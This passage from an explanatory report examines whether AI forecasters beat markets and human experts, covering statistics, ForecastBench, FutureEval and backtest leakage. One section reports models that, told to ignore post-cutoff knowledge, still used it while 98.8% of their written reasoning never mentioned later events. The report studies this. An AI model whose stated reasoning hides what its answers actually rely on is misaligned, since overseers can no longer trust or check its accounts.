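Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and an AI's gains on two questions in the same group have a correlation of ρ. Then n questions contain about as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 2,470 questions are equivalent to about 670 independent ones. If the researcher ignores the grouping, the standard error is too small by a factor of almost two, and nearly 20% of AIs with no true gain pass a test with a nominal threshold of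 5%.

Grouping contracts by event may not be enough either, because one polling error can decide bets on dozens of Senate and House races that an exchange lists as separate events. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that among traders with more than 100 trades, those who mostly bet on one side paid prices that implied a 51.0% win rate and won 59.6% of the time. An advantage that large would pass almost any test if their thousands of bets were treated as independent. But these traders had mostly bought the side that won, and the study concludes that data from one election are not enough to distinguish their advantage from luck.

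Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, used simulated traders whose true skill they knew to measure how ignoring links between events affects the false discovery rate. This is the share of supposedly skilled traders who actually have no skill. The rate was 0.4% to 0.6% when their test accounted for the links and 12.5% to 39.4% when it ignored them. The low figures assume that the researcher has modelled the links correctly, which is much harder with real events.

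A reader can do a rough check by counting how many separate surprises would have had to go the other way to erase the AI's lead. If one election or one rate decision would have been enough, the thousands of questions in the sample add little evidence that the AI is better.

### The best of many entrants

If 20 AIs without an edge each take a betting test with a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Out of 173 such AIs, about nine would pass. The same problem arises when a single developer tries 20 versions of a prompt and publishes the best one, because readers don't learn about the other 19. It also arises when startups announce trading profits, since those that lost money have little reason to announce it.

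Rankings are even less reliable than pass rates. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with about 100 questions and many contestants, and found that the winner is less likely to be among the most accurate forecasters than intuition suggests. When the field includes very accurate forecasters, the winner may not be among them.

Suppose 100 events each have a true chance of 50%, and one contestant knows this and answers 50% every time. Each of the other contestants errs by ten points per question, in random directions. On average, an erring contestant loses 0.01 per question to the perfect one, but the standard error over 100 questions is also 0.01, so about 16% of them will beat the perfect forecaster. With 100 such opponents, the perfect forecaster has practically no chance of winning. The top contestants will be those whose errors happened to fall toward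 the actual outcomes, and they probably won't be as lucky in the next contest.

Contestants may also stop reporting what they believe. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), the mathematician Niall MacKay describes soccer forecasting contests in a university department. Contestants who are slightly behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate, because a bold forecast that proves right is their best chance of finishing first. MacKay was leading the first contest and switched to cautious probabilities for the last few games. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the runner-up had been submitting all along.

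The simplest correction for many entrants is to divide the threshold by the number of entrants, which keeps the chance of even one false winner below 5%. Dominus (2026) reported in *The Copier Line* that, after a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 entries on the public leaderboard ForecastBench beat the price. But dividing the threshold also makes a real edge harder to detect. With 527 entrants, 80% power takes about 3.4 times as many questions as with one entrant, or about 8,400 for a five-point disagreement.

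Researchers who can tolerate a few false winners can limit the false discovery rate instead, which requires less data. Another option is to choose the winner on one set of questions and test only that winner on new ones. The second test needs no correction because it has only one entrant, provided nobody chooses a different winner after the first one fails.

### How rare lasting skill is

Pew Research Center (2026) followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks, and 44% of them made money. Traders who picked sides by coin flip would do about as well, so this figure isn't evidence of skill.

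Profits are also very concentrated. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of winning Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. This doesn't establish skill either, because some accounts bet far more than others, and the luckiest of the big bettors would top the list even if nobody had any skill.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues tried to separate skill from luck among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, using data from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains their method. They simulated each account's trading 10,000 times, keeping the events, prices, sizes and times of all its trades but randomizing the direction of its bets event by event. They counted an account as skilled if it had traded in at least ten events and its real profit beat at least 95% of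 the simulations.

By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners. Another 29.0% were ahead by an amount that luck could explain. According to Nechepurenko, this second group took 69% of all gains on the platform.

Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, wrote that about 3% of accounts "earn profits persistently". That share is probably too high, because with a 5% threshold, up to one in 20 of the accounts without skill will pass by luck. When the team classified accounts on some of the events and retested them on others it had randomly set aside, only 44% of the accounts labeled skilled kept the label. Luck alone would produce about 5%, so some of the skill is real.

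The retest also gives a rough estimate of what share of the accounts that passed the first test have real skill. The share is about 41% if skilled accounts always pass the retest, and 100% if they pass it only 44% of the time. Since 3.14% of all accounts passed the first test, this puts the share with lasting skill roughly between 1.3% and 3.1%. The true share may be lower, because the events in the retest came from the same years, so a trader with one lucky opinion about the 2024 election could have profited from it in both halves.

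Akey and colleagues are more doubtful. They found that monthly performance persists only modestly, and warn that this may reflect sample selection rather than skill, for instance if losing traders quit and drop out of the comparison. The successful traders in their study mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them. Three members of the team add in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) that the biggest losers do this too. So the winners' skill may lie partly in trading rather than in judging how likely an event is.

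Some winners may have inside information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) describes a second case, against a Google employee who allegedly used company data to make over $1.2 million on bets about Google's search rankings.

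Gómez-Cram's team used a separate rule to flag 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders: new accounts that bet heavily on one event and then stop trading. Nechepurenko points out that nobody has measured how often the rule is right. The skill test excludes such accounts because they trade in too few events, but it can't distinguish a trader who judges public information well from one who regularly gets inside tips. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners. Still, if any of the skilled accounts belong to insiders, the percentages overstate how many traders are skilled at judging public information, which is the skill an AI working from public sources would need.

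Mutual funds have a much longer record. Researchers measure a fund's skill by its alpha, the return it earns beyond that of a comparable portfolio of index funds. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, studied 2,076 American stock funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated how many funds had a true alpha of zero, worked out how many of those would look good by luck, and subtracted them from the apparent winners. After fees, 75.4% of funds had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha, and only 0.6% had positive alpha, a share too small to distinguish from none. Before fees, 9.6% had positive alpha, so some managers could pick stocks, but their fees offset nearly all of the benefit.

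Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing real funds with 10,000 simulated histories in which no fund had any skill. Few real funds earned enough to cover their costs. Before fees, the results were consistent with about 2.3% of funds beating the benchmark through skill by more than 2.5 percentage points a year.

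Both methods may miss real skill. In simulations, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* that the method of Barras and colleagues classifies 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha. Harvey and Liu (2022), in a paper also called *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's method can fail to detect skill even when some funds earn large extra returns. These criticisms are convincing enough that the 0.6% figure shouldn't be treated as precise. But they don't help an investor pick a fund, because they also show how hard it is to find skill in noisy returns.

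Real skill can also stop producing high returns. Barras and colleagues found that, of the funds that attracted the most new money over a five-year period, 18% were skilled during that period and 2.4% were skilled over the next five years. This fits a theory in which investors keep giving a good manager money until the fund is too big to repeat its returns. An AI with a real edge in small markets could run into the same limit.

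### What a passing result is worth

Suppose 1,000 developers each claim that their AI has an edge over the market, and 2% of the claims are true. The 2% is a guess, but a reasonable one given the figures for traders and funds. Each AI takes a test with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. Of the 20 with a real edge, 16 pass. Of the 980 without one, 49 pass by luck. So 65 AIs pass, and only 16 of them, or about 25%, have a real edge. The other 75% have none, even though the test passes only 5% of the AIs without an edge.

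With a threshold of 0.5% and power still at 80%, only about five AIs pass by luck, and about 77% of all the AIs that pass have a real edge. Keeping that power takes almost twice as many questions, about 4,670 instead of 2,470 for a five-point disagreement scored by the Brier rule. If the developer tightens the threshold without adding questions, power falls to about 46%, and about 65% of the AIs that pass have a real edge.

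The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of claims are true. If 10% are true, a pass at the 5% threshold is real 64% of the time. If 0.5% are true, it is real only 7% of the time. A developer could reasonably argue for a higher starting figure than human traders' records suggest, because an AI can read every filing and news report within minutes, but that argument needs evidence, such as a record from earlier AIs of the same type. The example is also generous to developers because it assumes that the questions are independent and that each developer makes only one attempt.

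Repeating the test screens out most of the AIs that passed by luck. If the 65 AIs that passed at the 5% level take a second test of the same size on new, unrelated questions, about 13 of the 16 with a real edge will pass again, along with two or three of the 49 that were lucky. About 84% of the AIs that pass both tests therefore have a real edge.

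## Live tests that score AI forecasts against prices and experts

The easiest way to test an AI on questions whose answers it can't have seen is to ask about the future. Two organizations run large live tests that do this. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against market prices and superforecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, where bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. In both, the best AI systems now do about as well as small groups of very good human forecasters. It is much less clear whether they do better than market prices, and of the two tests only ForecastBench makes that comparison.

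### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a certain 30 days. The other half are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally toward a forecaster's overall score, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have known outcomes so far, so those 57 count as much toward their score as 521 dataset questions.

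On the main leaderboard, called the tournament, entrants may use any tools they like, and ForecastBench shows them a price for each market question. By the day forecasts are due, that price is about ten days old. The scoring uses a newer one, the price on the due date. For a forecast f, a due-date price q and an outcome X (1 or 0), the score is

(f − X)² − (q − X)²,

averaged over questions. A negative score means that the forecaster was more accurate than the due-date price.

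The ten days between the two prices can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose ForecastBench shows entrants a price of 40%, good news lifts it to 70% by the due date, and the event happens. An AI that read the news and answered 65% has a squared error of 0.1225, much better than the 0.36 for the price it was shown. But ForecastBench compares it with the due-date price, which has an error of 0.09, so the AI scores +0.0325, or worse than the market. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 questions and found Brier scores of 0.0843 for the one shown and 0.0767 for the later one. An entrant that copied the price shown would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market on those questions. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because tournament entrants have tools, and an AI with a search engine can usually find the latest news, and often the latest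 price.

Subtracting the price's error also adjusts for difficulty. This adjustment is needed because no current AI has answered the questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, and a forecaster who got easier questions would otherwise look better. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that splits each result into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older AI by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new AI beats that older AI by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The model then rates the new AI and the superforecasters as equal, although they never answered the same question. This works only if the older AI was equally good in both years, and longer chains of comparisons add more error.

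The published leaderboard turns these scores into an index by adding back the average difficulty of all the questions, taking the square root, subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores about 50. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their lead over the price had not changed. The question pool had become harder, which lowers everybody's index, so two index numbers are comparable only if they come from the same day.

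### The parity claim and the reply

In the fall of 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues projected from a linear trend that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In early July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Forecasting Research Institute responded with its own data on July 16. Its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, gets forecasts from several language models, and has another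 model read their reasoning and produce a final probability. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in early results.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, so if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14.

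A high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with little data rarely finds one. The intervals that Dominus calculated in August for market questions give an idea of how little this test could rule out. Cassi led the superforecasters by 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.02 worse than theirs to 0.03 better. The whole gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in the overall scores a year earlier was 0.02. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than outperformance, and that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time.

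The scores themselves have stayed close. By October, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported an overall index of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI, with ordinary people at 62.8. An index of 68.9 is what someone would get by giving 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that all didn't, which is far from clairvoyance. Harford attributes the 68.9 to a "typical superforecaster", but it belongs to the median forecast of 39 of them. A median usually beats most of the people in it, so Cassi matched something harder to match than one typical superforecaster. (Cassi also pools several models, so both sides are aggregates of a sort.)

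Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast* eight days after the institute made it. The company objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. In randomized trials by the Good Judgment Project, the academic research that the company grew out of, teams consistently outperformed individuals. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, seem to the company to be effectively dataset questions. And GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the prices it was given, so the newer systems might be doing the same.

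The first two objections are right about what the comparison measures. Cassi matched 39 people who each gave one answer, and nobody knows how it would do against a team that argued for a week. The age of the human forecasts matters less than it seems on market questions, because ForecastBench compares each forecaster with the price on the same day. A human's 2024 forecasts can therefore be compared fairly with an AI's 2026 forecasts if prices were equally hard to beat in both years. Nobody has shown that they were, but relying on that assumption is a narrower problem than comparing raw scores from different years.

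Good Judgment's own evidence is weaker than its criticism. It says that AI has not equaled its superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no numbers and admits that the sample is small. The company would lose business if AI forecasts matched the ones it sells, which is a reason to want the data. It did publish figures comparing its superforecasters with Polymarket after the November midterms, in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On 16 races, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided.

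Much of that lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters put the Democrat's chance at 52%, compared with 43% on Polymarket, and the Democrat won. If Iowa alone had gone the other way, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters also gave the Democrats in Ohio and Michigan better chances than they had on Polymarket, and both won, so a single opinion about the national mood may account for most of the difference. The comparison included no AI forecasts.

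The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect a new round of superforecaster predictions in fall 2026, which should settle some of this. In October, Harford described that work as still under way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), dated November 19, still based its case that AI equals or beats top humans on ForecastBench on the July post. The institute had published no results from the new round by early December.

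### What copying the price would score

The institute itself first suspected copying in 2025, when Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 outperformed newer models on market questions, which seemed odd. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its answers were within half a percentage point of the price.

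Judging a score on these questions requires knowing the copying baseline, which is the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged. The leaderboard doesn't show this baseline, so Dominus calculated it. In August 2026, copying the price that entrants saw would have scored 70.9 on the market index. About three quarters of the entries (204 of 273) scored no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

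ForecastBench runs its own plain models on the same market questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Seeing the price improved the index in 29 of 30 such runs, by a median of 15.7 points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still less than they would have scored by repeating the price. So most of their apparent skill on market questions came from the price they were given, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse on the whole. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reaches a similar conclusion about frontier models over 25 rounds, though not about the superforecasters.

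The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one explained an answer by saying, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If copying the price disqualifies an AI's score, it should also count against the superforecasters' scores.

However, copying the due-date price cannot explain Cassi's lead, because an entrant who copied it exactly would score 72.3, four points below Cassi. But an AI can do better than copying a single price without much judgment of its own. Many questions on Manifold, where people bet play money, also have a real-money contract elsewhere, and an AI that submitted the real-money price might well beat Manifold's. Good Judgment described this possibility as "aggregating market prices with extra steps", and ForecastBench's scores can't rule it out.

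It is also hard to detect copying by comparing forecasts with prices. About half the market questions have prices below 5% or above 95%, and two forecasters who both think something is practically impossible will often give nearly the same number. One anonymous entry in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, which could be a sign of copying but isn't proof of it.

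### Did anyone beat the price?

Dominus tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. The analysis drew 2,000 random samples from each entry's questions to measure how much its average score could vary by luck. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better.

The figure of 442 overstates how many entries did worse than the price in their prompt. Dominus writes that these entries lost to the price they had been shown, but the test compares them with the due-date price, which is ten days newer. An entry that copied the shown price perfectly would be 0.0076 behind, and with a few thousand questions it might be counted among the 442. This does not weaken the finding that none was significantly better, and the newer price is the right comparison for an AI that can look up the current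 price.

Without the correction, two entries beat the price:

| Entry | Average score against the due-date price | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi (May 2026 version) | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus thinks it is fair to read these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi in July because it topped the leaderboard, and many of the questions that put it there were presumably still in the August data, so an entry that reached the top partly by luck would look good in both months. About 90 of the 527 entries were not clearly worse than the price. If none of those 90 had any edge, and their luck was independent,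 the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.004 is about 30%.

Cassi's margin is also suspiciously large. An AI would gain 0.022 by correctly disagreeing with the price by about 15 percentage points on every question, which would be extraordinary in a busy market. Luck could explain part of the margin, and weak prices could explain more. Of ForecastBench's four sources, only Polymarket trades in real money. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative pool people's forecasts, and Manifold traders risk only points. An AI could have a real edge of that size over such prices without being able to beat the price of a heavily traded contract.

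The questions where an AI can gain are also a minority. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by the market price and found that entrants did best relative to the price when it was close to 50%, and worst when it was close to 0 or 100%. The difference between those two groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead. Among the roughly 90 stronger entries, it was 0.013.

The arithmetic of the Brier score explains most of this. If a contract costs 3 cents and the event is impossible, a forecaster who knows that beats the price by 0.0009. If a contract costs 50 cents and the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who knows that beats the price by 0.04 on average, more than forty times as much. Caution can also hurt a forecaster's score at the extremes. An AI that answers 10% when the price is 1% and the price is right does worse than the price by 0.0081 on average, nine times the gain from knowing that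 the first event was impossible. In the middle of the range, an AI's random errors hurt its score just as much, but it has some chance of making up the loss with real information.

Since about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices near 0 or 100%, nearly all of Cassi's gain must have come from the others. To average a gain of 0.022 overall, it would have to differ from the price by about 21 points on each of those, and be right. A benchmark could detect an edge faster if it used fewer questions that the market has almost settled. The mix might also favor forecasters who got more of the uncertain questions, but Dominus checked this for the superforecasters and found that it changed their score by only 0.0006, to their disadvantage.

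### Professionals against bots on the same questions

FutureEval avoids most of the objections to ForecastBench's human comparison. Its human team is ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the platform. The Pros and the bots answer the same questions in the same week. The Pros can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see the forecasts or the discussion.

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest held from January to April 2026. Metaculus drew about a hundred of the bots' questions at random for the Pros, and 99 of them counted. The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half. To pick a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and took the top ten. This two-stage method keeps luck in the selection from inflating the team's score in the final test. For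 yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The contest does not use the Brier score. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

and if it doesn't, the same formula applies to the probabilities of "no". This is also a proper scoring rule, since it compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, say 49% instead of 60%. The Pros have been ahead in all six comparisons that Metaculus lists:

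| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The Summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, from which the interval in the table follows. The difference of 0.26 points is tiny, the same as saying 59.8% instead of 60%. The data fit a tie very well, but they would also fit a lead of several points for either side, so the p-value should not be read as a 93.5% chance that the two teams are equal. With this much noise, the test would reliably detect only a gap of about eight points or more, close to the Pros' lead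 in late 2024.

One surprise can change the average a lot, because logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the Pros give an event 3%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 110 points on that question. Over 99 questions, that lowers their average by 1.1, nearly the whole gap in Spring 2026. Luck of this kind could explain the change from Spring to Summer, but the drop in the Pros' lead from 20 points in mid-2025 to about one in Spring 2026 is far too large.

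This record undercuts one of Good Judgment's arguments. In July 2026 the company cited Metaculus's Pros as leading "by a large margin" in every contest. That was true of several earlier seasons, but not of the season that ended in April, whose results Metaculus published in September. FutureEval includes the fresh human forecasts and discussion that Good Judgment asked for, and the best bots still came very close to the Pros.

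Individual Pros have kept more of their advantage. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together in Spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places. In the summer they took six, including the top four. The pooled bots did better than that ranking suggests because pooling helps bots, as it does people, up to a point. A team of all 274 Summer bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, so adding weak bots to the ten best erased most of the progress since 2024. The rankings of individual bots also don't agree well between contests. Cassi, first on ForecastBench, came sixth among the bots in Spring 2026, although *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear differences within the top ten.

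### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup gets more press attention than FutureEval. It is a public contest for people and bots, with about fifty or sixty questions a season and $5,000 in prizes. In summer 2025, a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a TIME report quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Preseen, another startup's AI, came third in Spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Cup as of August 20. De Neufville works with Preseen and has a reason to be enthusiastic, but calls these "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

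Most entrants in the Cup are amateurs, and many answer only a few questions. Since the ranking adds up points over the season, somebody who skips most of the questions has little chance against a bot that answers them all. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, including all 32 who finished above the bot, and among those 54 the bot was below the middle. A plain Gemini bot had similar results in summer 2025, when it came 37th of 551 overall and 37th of the 51 who answered most of the questions.

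Startups' specialized bots have done much better than that, and finishing third or eighth is impressive against any set of competitors. But sixty questions are too few to rank the leaders reliably, especially when dozens of companies and hobbyists enter and the press reports on whichever bot did best. The Fall 2026 Cup runs until January 1, 2027, so it has no final ranking yet.

### Why beating people is different from beating a price

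Even a bot that won the Cup would not have shown that it could beat the crowd's combined forecast. Metaculus publishes such a forecast, the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent answers more weight. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, it has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, and nearly everyone who contributes to it does worse.

FutureEval sets a higher standard because the Pro team is an aggregate. But the team is ten people with no money at stake, and the contest's results don't include how a market price would have scored on the same questions. If the Pros and the bots both had a Brier score of 0.15 and the price on a busy exchange had 0.14, anyone who traded on either team's forecasts against that price would probably lose money.

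A tie may also be weak evidence about judgment if both teams look up the same prices. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but a Pro and a bot with a search engine can both find Polymarket's price on an election. If both start from that price and change it slightly, their scores will be close however well either one reasons. Good Judgment points to this reliance on market prices in the Financial Times's test on interest-rate decisions, where the AI cited market-based trackers in its explanations and was as accurate as the market.

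Comparing Cassi with the price indirectly, through the superforecasters, doesn't establish that Cassi beats the price. The superforecasters beat the price on ForecastBench, but that result rests on 57 questions from one month in 2024, the interval for their lead nearly includes zero, and the prices came mostly from sites without real money. Cassi matches the superforecasters, but that result allows Cassi to be 0.02 worse than they are, which is more than their whole lead of 0.0173 over the price.

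People and AI systems can also be wrong together. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A single 5% event proves little, but on questions like this, an AI that matches the experts perfectly also shares their mistake. A trader who expected faster progress would have beaten them both.

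## Tests on past events, and the risk of leaked answers

Live tests like ForecastBench can take years to collect enough known outcomes. Backtests avoid the wait by asking an AI to forecast as of a past date and scoring it immediately on outcomes that researchers already know. For their backtest in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 finished Polymarket contracts. That is more than the 2,470 questions needed to show that an AI's five-point disagreement with the market price is correct.

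In a test on past events, the AI may already have the answer. Leakage is information from after the forecast date that reaches the forecaster. Traders set the market price before anyone knew the outcome, so leakage usually makes the AI look better than it is. Real edges over the market are small, so even a small leak is enough to create a false one.

### Answers in the training data

The text used to train a language model ends at a cutoff date, which most developers publish. If an event happened before the cutoff, the training text may include the result, even if it doesn't include the forecasting question. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that any text written between the forecast date and the cutoff can contain information about the result. For example, the training text may include no report that a country entered a recession in 2023, but many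 later articles about layoffs there.

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how much a partial leak is worth. Let h be the forecast that the model would make honestly and X the outcome, and suppose that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to X. The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − X), so the squared error falls by

w(2 − w)(h − X)².

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the outcome gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. For example, if the event happens and a leak raises the forecast from 40% to 70%, the squared error drops from 0.36 to 0.09. Smaller leaks also matter. If an AI and a market price would both have a Brier score of 0.15 without leaks, and leaks move each of the AI's forecasts just 5% of the way to the outcome, the AI will seem to beat the price by about 0.015. This is six times the edge it would get from a correct five-point disagreement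 with the price.

Using only questions that resolved after a model's training cutoff reduces the risk of leaked answers, but published cutoffs are approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Biden met Xi in 2023, it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that it could have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and the date may not account for later rounds of training. A developer's standing instructions to a chatbot can also contain newer facts.

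Leaks can distort comparisons between AIs too. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about resolved questions from Manifold. On the full set of 208 questions, the averaged forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten large ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the difference was 8.9%. Much of the large models' advantage apparently came from their later cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place on the full set to ninth on the smaller one, although rankings based on 94 questions are noisy.

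### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Some researchers have tried to keep using older questions by telling the model to ignore anything it knows from after a set date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which 201 resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 276 after them. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 closed 48% of that gap. The instruction worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, closing 33%. Elections and wars get far more news coverage, which may make knowledge of them harder to suppress.

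Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal leaked answers. Among models trained to reason step by step, 98.8% of the written explanations didn't mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap in Brier score than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

The later questions might have been harder, so Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training had ended by then, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ran to about the end of the year. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, but slightly worse on questions after both cutoffs. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used later knowledge despite the instruction, either of the answers or only of the surrounding news.

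The 52% figure is less certain. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on questions that all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have read an outcome. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 relative to the crowd's forecasts. A model knows most about the months just before its cutoff, and that knowledge goes stale. Staleness may also explain part of the gap that Li, Wang and colleagues measured. Zhang and Stadie prove that a researcher cannot tell staleness from leakage by scores alone, however many questions are added. The same proof shows that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't establish that a backtest is free of leakage.

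### Search results from the future

Most serious AI forecasters also search for news. In a backtest, the search has to stop at the forecast date, and researchers often rely on a search engine's date filter for this. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September. One result, dated January 14, 2024, highlighted the prize. This can happen because publishers update pages without changing the date, and because comments and sidebars show current news next to old articles.

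Even genuine old articles can hint at later events, because the search engine ranks them using current information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 returned prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Somebody searching in 2018 would probably not have seen a laboratory near the top. Similarly, a search about a possible war may favor the articles that turned out to be right.

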